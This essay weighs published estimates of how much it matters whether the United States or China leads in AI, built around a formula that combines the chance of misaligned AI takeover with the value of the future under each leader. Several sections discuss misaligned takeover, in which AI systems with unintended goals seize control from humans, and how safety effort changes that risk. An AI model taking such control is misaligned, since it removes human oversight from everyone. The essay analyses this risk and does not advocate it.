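# How much does it matter which nation leads in AI? Published estimates of the difference to the future

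## What an estimate has to compare

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI systems. Many people in the field expect AI to outperform humans at most work this century, and some have asked how much it matters which country leads when that happens. Forecasters, AI safety researchers, national security analysts and scenario writers have published answers, a few in numbers and most in words. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first". Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* quotes this line and others like it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, said in a comment on OscarD's *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (2025) that he "may actually slightly prefer a CCP-dominated AI future".

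(AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, which governs China. Most of the published judgments concern its rule and say little about the Chinese people.)

Aschenbrenner and Dai may disagree only about the CCP, or they may also disagree about how much a lead in AI decides, which country would build the technology more carefully, or what makes a distant future good. Readers can't tell which from a one-line verdict. Such a verdict depends on the value of the future if the United States leads minus its value if China leads. Calculating that difference requires first defining what it means to lead and how to score an entire future.

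### Three things "China wins" can mean

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, offered the most modest definition at a conference in September 2025. He said the race is about getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, and "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). On that definition, China wins if Chinese firms have the best or most widely used models. Krishnan suggested tracking how much text each country's models process, which Axios called aspirational because Chinese usage is hard to measure.

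Sources differ on how to measure a lead in AI. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has written of a 12-to-24-month American lead in the capabilities of the best systems. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, a newsletter post based on an article in *Foreign Affairs*, counts five races: to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations, to bring it into the economy, to shape the world's AI technology, and a "race to the bottom". According to the post, the United States may be narrowly ahead on innovation but is in a more precarious position on everything else.

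A lead of this kind can disappear with the next release, and by itself it determines little about the long run. One writer at the Council on Foreign Relations asks what could happen during a gap of perhaps six months that would put the winning country in a fundamentally different position. The usual answer is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. If the Chinese state controlled such a system, "China wins" would mean something much more serious than a large market share.

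Several things have to happen before a commercial lead turns into that. A Chinese company has to build the system, the state has to take command of it, and the system has to do what its operators want. Researchers call that last problem alignment. A bad enough failure would lead to a misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend take control from humans, and neither Beijing nor Washington wins. Tomás B. (2025) takes this danger seriously but sets it aside for the sake of argument in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, and asks whether anyone has justified the assumption that an AGI serving the American government would be better than one serving the CCP. One commenter replied that before asking what national leaders would do with an obedient superintelligence, one has to ask whether that nation's laboratories are likely to produce one.

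In its most extreme sense, "China wins" means that the CCP governs the world, or enough of it to decide how the future goes. The fear is lock-in, where a set of rulers, institutions or values becomes practically impossible to change. Past empires fell to rebellion, succession crises and rivals. A government with superintelligence might be able to prevent all three.

In public debate, people often switch between these meanings without saying so. Panickssery collects statements by the investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Senator Ted Cruz and others, and finds three threats in them. China might overthrow the American government, perhaps while taking over the world. It might win something like a second cold war, leading other countries to copy its institutions out of admiration for its wealth. Or the CCP might merely make itself impossible to overthrow at home. Panickssery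 thinks most of the statements read as warnings of conquest, a fear he considers unfounded. But the passage he quotes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is about autocracies whose repression would become extremely hard to reform or overthrow, which could happen without any foreign conquest.

A leading country can also spread its values without governing other countries. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) describes three ways this might happen. The first is breakaway technical dominance, after which the winner's culture spreads with its technology, as British law and language spread with the steam engine. The second is values built into products that other countries adopt; Chinese regulations already require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values". The third is rules that the rivals negotiate, as Washington and Moscow did for nuclear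 weapons. Drexel, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts that either side will get a lead big enough for hegemony. If he is right, Chinese norms could still spread widely through cheap software without Beijing governing anyone outside China.

It helps to define the leading nation narrowly, as the one whose developers or government hold the most capable AI systems when AI begins to outperform people at most work. State command of superintelligence, world rule and lock-in might follow, but each has its own probability. The same caution applies to an American win. *Contain and verify*, by a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, points out that the United States could reach AGI first, and safely, and still face a complicated endgame.

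### Scoring a whole future

The philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell published a scale for comparing outcomes this large in *The basic case for better futures* (2025). The extinction of all life that began on Earth scores 0, and the best feasible future scores 1. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* defines "best feasible" as the 99.99th percentile of the futures a person thinks could happen, weighted by likelihood, which leaves a one in ten thousand chance of a better one. A future with at least 90% of the best feasible future's value counts as near-best, and one with at least half counts as mostly great.

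The scores measure how much futures differ in value, as well as ranking them. A future that scores one half is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. This definition makes it possible to multiply scores by probabilities and add up the results. It also makes scores hard to assign with confidence, since few people have settled opinions about gambles of that size.

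*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) describes a "common-sense utopia", a society like today's with its worst flaws gone and plenty of everything people now want. MacAskill puts it near the bottom of the scale because he thinks the best feasible futures would be far better still. In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one of his collaborators warns against picturing a tiny score as a barren or hollow world. A reader may reasonably reject MacAskill's placement. Someone who thinks a free and prosperous life for everybody is already close to the best possible will put the common-sense utopia near 1, and will judge the two countries mainly by whether they would deliver it. A reader who shares MacAskill's view will care more about which country would go on to discover and build something better.

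The scale also needs negative values, because a future with enough suffering could be worse than extinction. MacAskill's series focuses mostly on making good futures better, but he accepts that such outcomes are possible and that preventing them might deserve priority.

Many who use this sort of scale give almost all the weight to the very long run. Their reasoning, known as longtermism, rests largely on the number of future lives. If civilisation survives and spreads beyond Earth, it could last for something like a billion years and contain vastly more lives than this century. If those lives count as much as present ones, nearly everything of value comes after this century. MacAskill and Trammell divide the value of any action into its effects up to 2100 and its effects afterwards, and a longtermist picks an action whose effects after 2100 are the best or nearly the best.

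This choice matters, and many people who write about China do not make it. A war over Taiwan, or the spread of Chinese police surveillance to poorer countries, might dominate a national security analyst's judgment. On a scale of a billion years, the same events count for little unless they alter what comes after. MacAskill does not claim that only the long run counts. He allows for special obligations to people alive now, and he does not require consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong. He does not require objective moral facts either, since anyone who doubts they exist can read "value" as whatever they would want after ideal reflection.

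The score also depends on who is reflecting. Tomás B., who says he is a citizen of neither country, asks what his life would be like as an outsider under each system. An American senator would probably start with a different question, and could reach a different score while agreeing with him on all the facts.

### The formula

MacAskill and Trammell treat the expected value of the future as roughly the product of two numbers: the probability of getting through this century without losing nearly everything, and the expected value of the future if that happens. Comparing two leaders takes one such product for each. Write L for the leading nation, m(L) for the chance of a misaligned AI takeover when L leads, and v(L) for the value of the future if humans keep control. Then:

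V(L) = (1 − m(L)) × v(L)

D = V(US) − V(China)

D is the estimate. A positive D means that an American lead is better, a negative D that a Chinese lead is. Since leading and ruling are different things, v(L) splits once more:

v(L) = c × w(L) + (1 − c) × w0

| Symbol | The question it stands for |
|---|---|
| m(L) | If L leads, how likely are humans to lose control to AI? |
| c | If humans keep control, how likely is the lead to become lasting control of the future? |
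| w(L) | How good is the future if L controls it? |
| w0 | How good is the future if no single country controls it? |

Substituting the last equation into the others and rearranging gives a form that shows where a difference can come from:

D = (1 − m(US)) × c × (w(US) − w(China)) + (m(China) − m(US)) × v(China)

The ruler term, before the plus sign, is the gap between an American-controlled future and a Chinese-controlled one, multiplied by the chance that anybody gets control and the chance that humans are still in charge. The safety term, after it, is the extra takeover risk that comes with a Chinese lead, multiplied by what a takeover would destroy. If c is close to zero, the ruler term nearly disappears however bad the CCP would be. If the takeover risk is the same whichever country leads, the safety term is zero and w0 no longer matters, because it appears only in that term.

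The two parts can also favor different countries. The opening post of the discussion *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?* (x risk is existential risk, the danger of extinction or something comparable) predicts that governments will at some point have to shut down profitable AI projects, and expresses doubt that the United States would do it. Someone could share that view, think the CCP would be a much worse ruler, and not know the sign of D.

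The formula simplifies by scoring a takeover at 0. MacAskill and Trammell think that on many moral views a future under misaligned AI would be very unlikely to be worth exactly zero. They note that its value could even be negative, if the AI spread through space and displaced alien civilisations that would have made better use of it. Giving takeover a small positive score shrinks the safety part of D, since less is lost. The formula also has no separate term for a war between the two countries, so v(L) has to include the damage from one.

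Using a single c for both leaders is also a simplification. Panickssery regards China as inward-looking and would presumably give it a smaller chance of ending up in charge of everyone, in which case w0 enters the ruler part as well. And w0 covers very different worlds, including one where the CCP is permanently safe from overthrow inside China but has strong rivals outside, and one with a lasting balance among democracies.

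The value of a particular policy also differs from D. Another commenter under Tomás B.'s post observed that hardly anyone faces a choice between AGI in America and AGI in China. The choice looks more like whether China reaches AGI 6 to 12 months after America or 3 to 6 months after. A policy that lengthens the gap by a few months changes the probability that China leads. Its value is D times that change, together with any effect the longer gap has on m.

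Most published judgments address only some of these terms. Krishnan's market share is not one of them, though it might be an input to c. Tomás B. asks only about w. Cruz predicts that a Chinese victory would make AI "a tool for global surveillance and control", which implies a low w(China) and assumes a high c. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the assumption of a high c became common in Washington after the release of ChatGPT, when officials took up the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance.

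Aschenbrenner covers more of the comparison than most. Besides the line about the torch of liberty, he makes a claim about m, that American leadership is the only path to safe AGI. According to a reply in the existential-risk discussion, people who call a Chinese win worse usually mean that the far future would be less valuable, not that takeover would be more likely, and some go back and forth between the two. None of the statements in Panickssery's collection addresses w0, how good the future would be if no country won.

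## Whether a lead in AI becomes control of the future

The size of D depends heavily on c, the chance that a lead in AI turns into lasting control. If c is 0.9, the estimate depends mostly on the estimator's opinions of the two governments. Lowering c to 0.05 without changing those opinions makes the ruler term eighteen times smaller.

Few authors publish a number for c, so readers have to infer it from their arguments. Aschenbrenner's would be close to 1. He makes his case in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). It goes roughly like this:

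1. AI automates research. Billions of artificial scientists and engineers, each smarter than the smartest human, work day and night.
2. Weapons improve at the same speed. A century of military progress takes less than a decade, and robot factories build the results in huge numbers.
3. The country in front outclasses every rival. A lead of one to three years could be decisive, and if AI improves fast enough, a lead of months might be.
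4. The advantage extends even to nuclear weapons, because the leader can find and disable a rival's arsenal before anyone fires it.
5. A dictator with this power can impose his will on other countries and make his rule permanent at home, with robotic soldiers and police who never mutiny.

From this he concludes that the survival of freedom and democracy is at stake in the race.

All five steps have to hold. If each has a 90% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the whole chain has a 59% chance. At 80% per step the chance is 33%, and at 50% it is 3%. Very fast research would make all the later steps easier. But a reader who seriously doubts two or three of the steps can't reasonably keep c near 1, unless there is some other route from a lead to control.

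### Where the argument could fail

People who expect superintelligence disagree about the first step. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on the AI 2027 scenario, describes the dispute. Skeptics expect a shortage of computing power to hold back automated research, because researchers need chips to run experiments. The scenario's team replied that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips, and estimated that the climb to superintelligence would take about a year. Part of their evidence was a survey of AI researchers, most of whom said that a lot of AI help without extra chips would make their work somewhat faster, a gain that would have to compound many times to produce a climb that short.

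A superintelligence in a data center still needs factories to build its weapons. Alexander cites Willow Run, a Second World War plant that was producing a bomber an hour three years after the US government asked Ford to build it. AI 2027 assumes that superintelligence could manage a comparable industrial conversion in one year, and Alexander admits he is skeptical.

China starts with far more of the necessary equipment. According to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation in 2024 and the United States had 393,700. China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. CSIS is less sure that China puts AI to use faster. In one survey, 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones, but Microsoft estimated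 that 15% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26% in the United States.

If production capacity matters as much as research, the same lead is worth more to China than to the United States. A commenter under *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* (2026) thinks most of AI's strategic gains might come from industrial automation, and that China has a reasonable chance of getting them. The commenter expects such a win to be less decisive and less permanent than the sudden takeover people usually imagine.

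**Nuclear deterrence.** Aschenbrenner's main historical example of a technological lead deciding a war is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Unlike Iraq, China has hundreds of nuclear weapons, which could deter such an attack.

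Aschenbrenner answers that better sensors could locate submarines and mobile launchers, that swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage warheads, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Nobody has any of these yet. The leading country would have to be very sure that they would work almost perfectly the first time, because it could never test them in a real war. To show how good missile defence already is, Aschenbrenner mentions an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders stopped "99%" of about 300 missiles. At that rate about three would get through, and if they carried nuclear warheads they could destroy three cities. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, expects that even a successful first strike on China's infrastructure would bring swift and devastating retaliation.

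This objection is strong against a lead of a few months. It gets weaker as the lead grows, because Aschenbrenner is right that nobody knows what decades of extra weapons research would produce. But the rival would be improving its sensors and defences in the meantime, with AI only slightly worse than the leader's.

**Theft.** Aschenbrenner himself gives the best reason to doubt that a lead would last. He thinks American laboratories guard their secrets so badly that China could steal the main algorithms, which someone could explain "in a one-hour call", and the weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. China could then use the weights to start its own automated research. He wants the laboratories locked down. If that fails, an American lead might end as soon as China copies the weights.

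The same applies to a Chinese lead. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. Stolen model weights are of limited use to a follower without enough chips to run them.

**Fast following.** A rival can also catch up legally by studying what the leader releases. Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years. He says Anthropic's Mythos model seemed to lead in hacking until new tests showed that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 did about as well.

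Armed forces are also slow to field new models. Graylin writes that the Pentagon can take more than 12 months to certify a model for classified work, and he cites reports that planners of recent American operations in Iran used a model that was 20 months old. A three-month lead at the frontier means little to an army that is more than a year behind it. Graylin's example is a good reason not to equate having the best model in a laboratory with military power, though a government that believed a model was a decisive weapon would probably certify it faster.

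Laboratories may also stop releasing models during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI. Alexander expects companies to keep their systems to themselves at that point and use their chips for further progress. Followers would then have much less to copy.

### Whether the leader would take control

A country could have a decisive advantage and choose not to use it. The coalition that defeated Iraq's army in 1991 left Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years. The United States did not conquer the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons.

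Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer Beijing a deal once it's clear that America will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on dangerous weapons and AI. The CCP would keep governing China. Panickssery sees a different possibility in some of the warnings about China, that a winning America could promptly overthrow the Chinese government. These futures are very different, so anyone making an estimate has to choose one or assign each a probability.

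Aschenbrenner says he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone, but he thinks its record makes that too dangerous to rely on.

So the chance of control may depend on who leads, and the formula then needs two values, c(US) and c(China). The difference in v, the value of the future if humans keep control, becomes:

v(US) − v(China) = c(US) × (w(US) − w0) + c(China) × (w0 − w(China))

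If the United States would settle for a deal and the CCP would seek world rule, then c(US) is small, the first product is close to zero, and the benefit of an American lead is almost entirely that it prevents Chinese rule. The world then gets w0, the future that no single country controls. Aschenbrenner's plan also leads to w0, so his case depends on w0 being good, including for the people who would go on living under the CCP. If the CCP would not seek world rule either, both products are small and the choice of ruler hardly affects the estimate.

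### What CNAS and RAND conclude

CNAS disagrees with Aschenbrenner about how automatically a lead in AI would become control of the future. Its August 2026 report concludes that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance" for either country. A government would have to find valuable tasks that AGI can do more cheaply than the alternatives, and in some areas that might be unworkable. The report describes five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries: economic growth, influence over information, new weapons, loss of control over AI, and the political effects that follow. It also considers four situations, from both countries pursuing AGI to both having it.

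CNAS assumed that AGI exists or soon will, and reasoned from the history of US-China rivalry and international relations rather than from calculations. It calls this method "informed speculation". CNAS defines AGI as AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks, while Aschenbrenner's claims are about systems far beyond human ability. A person could accept CNAS's conclusion about AGI and still believe that superintelligence would be decisive. CNAS and Aschenbrenner disagree over how quickly AGI would lead to superintelligence.

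RAND, an American policy research organisation, took a more structured approach. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, and interviewed 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. They revised the scenarios after the interviews and ended up with eight:

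| Who gains | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Nobody, because development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues conclude that the most important factor may be how many actors can build AGI. If AGI stays expensive to build, only a few governments and companies will have it. If it becomes cheap, even the first country to build it will face many others with the same technology. The interviewees generally resisted describing the outcome as a simple win or loss for the United States.

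None of the eight scenarios has China conquering the world. In Authoritarian Advantage, the one where China dominates, it sells surveillance systems and infrastructure across Latin America, Africa and the Middle East while unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States. The New '90s, the equivalent for an American lead, is named after the years following the Cold War, when the United States had no serious rival, a period that has since ended. Pavel and colleagues gave the scenarios no probabilities. They chose them for the size of their consequences, yet described Chinese dominance as a large loss of American influence, far short of permanent world rule.

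They also say it is unclear whether technical leadership brings a geopolitical advantage at all, because a fast follower might get most of the benefits unless a lack of chips stops it from catching up.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), another RAND study, models that question with two competing economies. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they own. Better AI leads to wider use, which produces experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. These effects strengthen a lead, while the spread of technology to the follower and the time investment takes work against it.

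The balance between these forces matters greatly. Over five years, a 12-month lead would shrink to about two months if it fell by 30% a year, but would grow to nearly four years if it rose by 30% a year.

Sytsma ran the model with thousands of combinations of assumptions, because nobody knows the right ones. Some combinations produced convergence, and others produced runaway dominance from modest initial leads. An intelligence explosion was enough to cause dominance, but profits and experience could also cause it. A follower that acted early could often delay or avoid this slower kind of dominance, but had little chance against an established intelligence explosion.

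This is some of the best support for a fairly high c, because it adds a route that doesn't depend on Aschenbrenner's first step. But it has serious limits. The model assumes that AGI works reliably and can replace human labor perfectly, and it leaves out misuse and loss of control. It also ends with economic dominance, which a country would still have to turn into political control over a rival with nuclear weapons.

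### The temptation to strike first

People who believe that superintelligence is decisive have a reason to start a war before anyone has it. Alexander uses nuclear weapons as an example. If Russia had heard that America would have the bomb the next year and would be willing to use it, Russia could have surrendered or gambled on destroying the program. If America had the bomb and knew that Russia would soon have it too, America could have attacked at once or accepted the Cold War. According to Alexander, the mathematician John von Neumann favored attacking in 1947.

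Alexander applies the same logic to AI. If both governments expect the United States to reach superintelligence three months before China, Beijing may consider a desperate act such as bombing American data centers. Once ahead, Washington would be tempted to use its advantage before it disappeared. Alexander hopes the same fear could push the two sides into a deal, but leaves readers to judge how likely that is.

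Aschenbrenner expects governments to have strong incentives to disable each other's computing clusters, and thinks there is a real chance that the final stage of the race will take place during a world war. He doubts that a treaty could prevent this. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s partly because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating, whereas a country that secretly broke an AI agreement could gain a decisive advantage.

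In RAND's Mushroom Cloud Computing scenario, China sees the American lead growing, fears economic strangulation and considers using force, perhaps against Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Pavel and colleagues compare this to Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor, but note that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and close trade ties with its rival, which might restrain it. They also suggest that beliefs about AGI could cause a war even if the beliefs are wrong. Someone who thinks c is 0.1 therefore still has reason to worry about leaders who think it is 0.9.

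The risk exists whichever country leads. CNAS recommends that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagree about whether the danger is greatest in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself.

Most published estimates mention war but leave it out of the comparison. Aschenbrenner warns about war at length, then argues for a larger American lead without asking how much that would add to the danger. Including war in the formula requires two more numbers, the chance of war (h) and the share of the future's value it would destroy (k). The expected value of the future then falls by the fraction h × k, so a 10% chance of a war that would destroy a fifth of that value lowers it by 2%.

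If h and k are the same under both leaders, war reduces both sides of the comparison by the same proportion and D barely changes. War matters to the comparison when one leader makes it more likely, but none of these authors says which leader that would be. For a longtermist, k could be small even for a nuclear war if civilisation recovered with decent institutions, but it would be large if the survivors never recovered or a tyranny emerged.

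### How far behind China is

If a lead of months can be decisive, the number of months matters. Published figures disagree by a factor of about ten.

In an essay that also discusses data from April 2026, Graylin writes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed to two or three months, from 12 to 14. He doesn't explain how this was measured. He adds that Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which he treats as a lead of one to two years. Anthropic's figure is similar, at 12 to 24 months.

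Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The usual method counts the months between an American model reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. Aschenbrenner did a rough version of this in 2024, when he noted that the Chinese model Yi-Large seemed about as good as GPT-4, which had come out more than a year earlier. This method covers only released models, so it will understate the American lead if American companies hold back their best systems for longer than Chinese companies do. Alexander's method measures what each country could train in principle, and would overstate the lead if Chinese researchers used their chips more efficiently, though he doesn't think they do.

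Graylin's figure is the newest and the least well supported. It is a reasonable warning that the gap may be small, but not a reliable estimate of its size.

Today's gap is also a poor guide to how much a lead of the same length would matter during an intelligence explosion. If automated research ran ten times faster than research does now, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the current pace. Aschenbrenner relies on this reasoning when he says that months could separate roughly human-level AI from something far beyond it. For anyone who rejects a fast explosion, a three-month lead is close to a tie.

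### What a few months of lead are worth

Policy mostly changes how far China trails, as the commenter under *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* pointed out, so the value of a policy can be a small fraction of D. One that adds a few months to the gap is worth:

(fall in the probability of Chinese control) × (value of the future otherwise − w(China))

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a future under Chinese control is worth 0.2, any other future under human control is worth 0.6, and c is 0.5. Ignoring takeover risk, D is 0.2. If a policy lowers the chance that China leads from 10% to 8%, the chance of Chinese control falls from 5% to 4%. The policy is then worth 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, or a fiftieth of D.

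A gain that small is easy to cancel. If the policy also made developers hurry, and this raised the chance of a misaligned takeover by one percentage point, the loss would be about 0.006. If it made a war that destroys a fifth of the future's value four percentage points more likely, the loss would be about 0.005. So a person can be right that Chinese control would be a catastrophe and still support a policy that makes the future worse. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026), written for RAND, advises the United States to put avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race, apparently for a similar reason.

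In both of the commenter's scenarios, with China 6 to 12 months behind or 3 to 6, the United States gets AGI first. The extra months may therefore barely change the chance of Chinese control, and mostly affect whether America is far enough ahead to dominate or has a close rival. How much that matters depends on w(US) − w0, the difference in value between an American-controlled future and one that nobody controls. How bad the CCP is doesn't determine whether that difference is positive.

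Policies also differ enormously in how much they would change the length of the American lead. Alexander estimates that the AI safety laws under discussion would add 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model, cutting a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8 times. He assumes the tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. If equal ratios of computing power are worth equal amounts of time, those laws would shorten the lead by three to six days. Selling China advanced chips could matter far more. Alexander cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such sales would reduce the American advantage to about double. Starting from a tenfold advantage, that would shorten the lead by roughly 8 to 17 months on the same assumptions.

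Washington has since allowed Nvidia to sell one such chip, the H200, to China. Beijing has required its companies to get approval before buying it, and Graylin reports remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggesting that none had been sold. China has reasons to want to depend less on American chips, even if that means a wider gap in the meantime.

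## Whether the leader's identity changes the risk of losing control of AI

Many people who want the United States to lead believe that misaligned AI takeover would be more likely if China led, but few say by how much. In the formula, this belief means that m(China) is higher than m(US).

The most explicit judgment comes from an October 2025 comment on LessWrong, a forum where people have long argued about AI risk, in a discussion of why a Chinese win might be worse for existential risk. The commenter attributes roughly two fifths of the harm of a Chinese win to a higher chance of misaligned takeover, and the rest to a worse far future if no such takeover happens. The commenter confirmed that the second part includes the CCP using obedient AI to conquer the world.

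The commenter gave no figure for the total harm, and it can't be calculated from the split alone. The previous section used invented values of 0.2 for a future under Chinese control, 0.6 for any other human-controlled future, and 0.5 for c. With those values and a 40% takeover risk under an American lead, the two-fifths share requires a 60% risk under a Chinese lead, and D is 0.2. If a Chinese-controlled future is instead worth 0.5, the same split requires a risk of only about 44% under a Chinese lead, and D falls to 0.05, a quarter of its earlier value.

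The commenter added that China is most likely to win if the two countries are close, and that a close race probably makes developers on both sides hurry. Some of the extra risk in futures where China leads may therefore come from the race. In a hypothetical set of 100 futures, the United States is far ahead in 50, and takeover risk in those is 30%. In the other 50 the race is close, each country leads half the time, and takeover risk is 50% whichever country leads. The average risk is then 50% when China leads and about 37% when the United States leads, a gap of about 13 points even though the leader's identity has no effect on the risk.

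Someone who mistakes that gap for an effect of Chinese leadership may support measures that intensify the race, which would raise the risk in both countries.

Another participant in the discussion doubted that people's stated reasons are their real ones. This participant had heard the same person say that China mattered because of takeover risk and, in different company, that it mattered because of Chinese values, and guessed that people usually pick the justification most likely to persuade their listeners. Someone else replied that this did not match their experience. The two reasons have different practical consequences. If takeover risk is the main worry, a Chinese laboratory with excellent safety practices would remove most of the objection to a Chinese lead. If the worry is the CCP's values, excellent safety practices could make things worse, because the AI would reliably do what the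 CCP wanted.

### One attempt to put numbers on it

niplav (2024), in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, gave a separate takeover risk for each leader. The analysis is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain quantity at random many thousands of times and averages the results. It scores extinction at 0. A future in which an international consortium builds the technology without time pressure scores 1, so the numbers are not directly comparable with MacAskill and Trammell's scale. The average inputs are these:

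| Who builds transformative AI first | Chance of catastrophe | Value if there is none | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, in a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| China, in a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China, with the United States not racing | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| An international consortium | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

D is the difference between the first two rows, about 0.215. The safety term accounts for 0.08 of that, or 37%, which is close to the two fifths in the LessWrong comment. Both guesses come from the same community, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, but the calculation shows how the comment's estimate might be worked out.

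niplav gave China the higher risk because the alignment problem seemed to have less traction there, and because discussion of AI in many East Asian countries seemed to focus on consciousness. Several considerations kept the figure from going above 20%. Alignment may be easy or hard regardless of how much effort anyone makes. A Chinese government that became convinced of the danger could impose constraints throughout the country, whereas an American president who said the same thing would start a partisan fight. Chinese politicians are also more likely to have studied science or engineering.

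The 10% for the United States is deliberately low; niplav's personal estimate was about 55%. If the American risk were 55% and the Chinese risk still ten points higher, D would fall to about 0.15 and the safety term would make up more than half of it. The more likely a takeover is under either leader, the less it matters which government would rule without one.

In the simulation, racing scored 0.754 on average and letting China go first scored 0.722. Racing would lose that lead if it were less than four percentage points more dangerous than assumed. The simulation also has a flaw that makes racing look worse. It assumes that China is one year behind, but draws each country's date of success independently from a very wide range, so China wins about 47% of the races. niplav acknowledged that this method exaggerates the gaps between the two dates. Racing would score higher if the American lead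 held up more often. Trying to persuade China to join a consortium beat racing if the attempt had a 20% chance of success, but not at 10%.

### The case that an American lead is safer

The simplest argument that an American lead would reduce the risk of losing control of AI has three steps: developers can keep superintelligence under control using something like current methods, doing so requires extra money and time, and American laboratories are much more likely than Chinese ones to spend them. A LessWrong commenter who laid this out found the third step reasonable but thought the first was unlikely. If there is a 20% chance that control is possible with a feasible amount of extra money and time, and American developers would spend it 60% of the time and Chinese developers 30% of the time, an American lead reduces the risk of AI takeover by six percentage points. If that chance is 80%,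 the reduction is 24 points.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) examines how much the extra spending could achieve. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes five plans that assume progressively less willingness to deal with the problem. In Plan D, a small team inside a company gets limited computing power to reduce the risk. In Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. He estimates a takeover risk of 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

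That range is 68 percentage points wide, while niplav's estimates for the two countries differ by ten. If Greenblatt is even roughly right, a careful Chinese project would be far safer than a careless American one, and nationality matters mainly because it affects how much care the leader takes. Considering only his two extreme plans, each ten-point rise in the chance that a country follows Plan A rather than the other lowers its takeover risk by about seven points.

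The minimum effort Greenblatt has in mind isn't very expensive. In the LessWrong discussion, he said he thinks that spending 5% more than commercial interest dictates would give developers a reasonable chance of avoiding takeover, though the risk might still be about 50%. He was correcting someone who had described him as believing that this extra spending could greatly reduce the danger.

Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten that American safety laws would add 1% or 2% to training costs, less than Greenblatt's 5%. People who had worked at AI laboratories told him that most of that cost would come from complexity, staff and delay. If an advantage in computing power is worth as much time as Alexander assumes, even 5% would use up only one or two weeks of an American lead. The US could spare that with a lead of two or three months, and certainly with a lead of a year. At least for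 this modest level of caution, the leader's willingness to spend the money therefore matters more than the length of its lead.

A long lead would matter more for time-consuming precautions, such as stopping for six months to study a model that behaves strangely. One participant in the LessWrong discussion considered this a somewhat bigger reason to support American leadership than the prospect of a Chinese government with an obedient superintelligence. The United States could use a larger lead for safety work without needing Beijing's cooperation. The participant was uncertain and would not have been surprised to reverse this ranking six months later.

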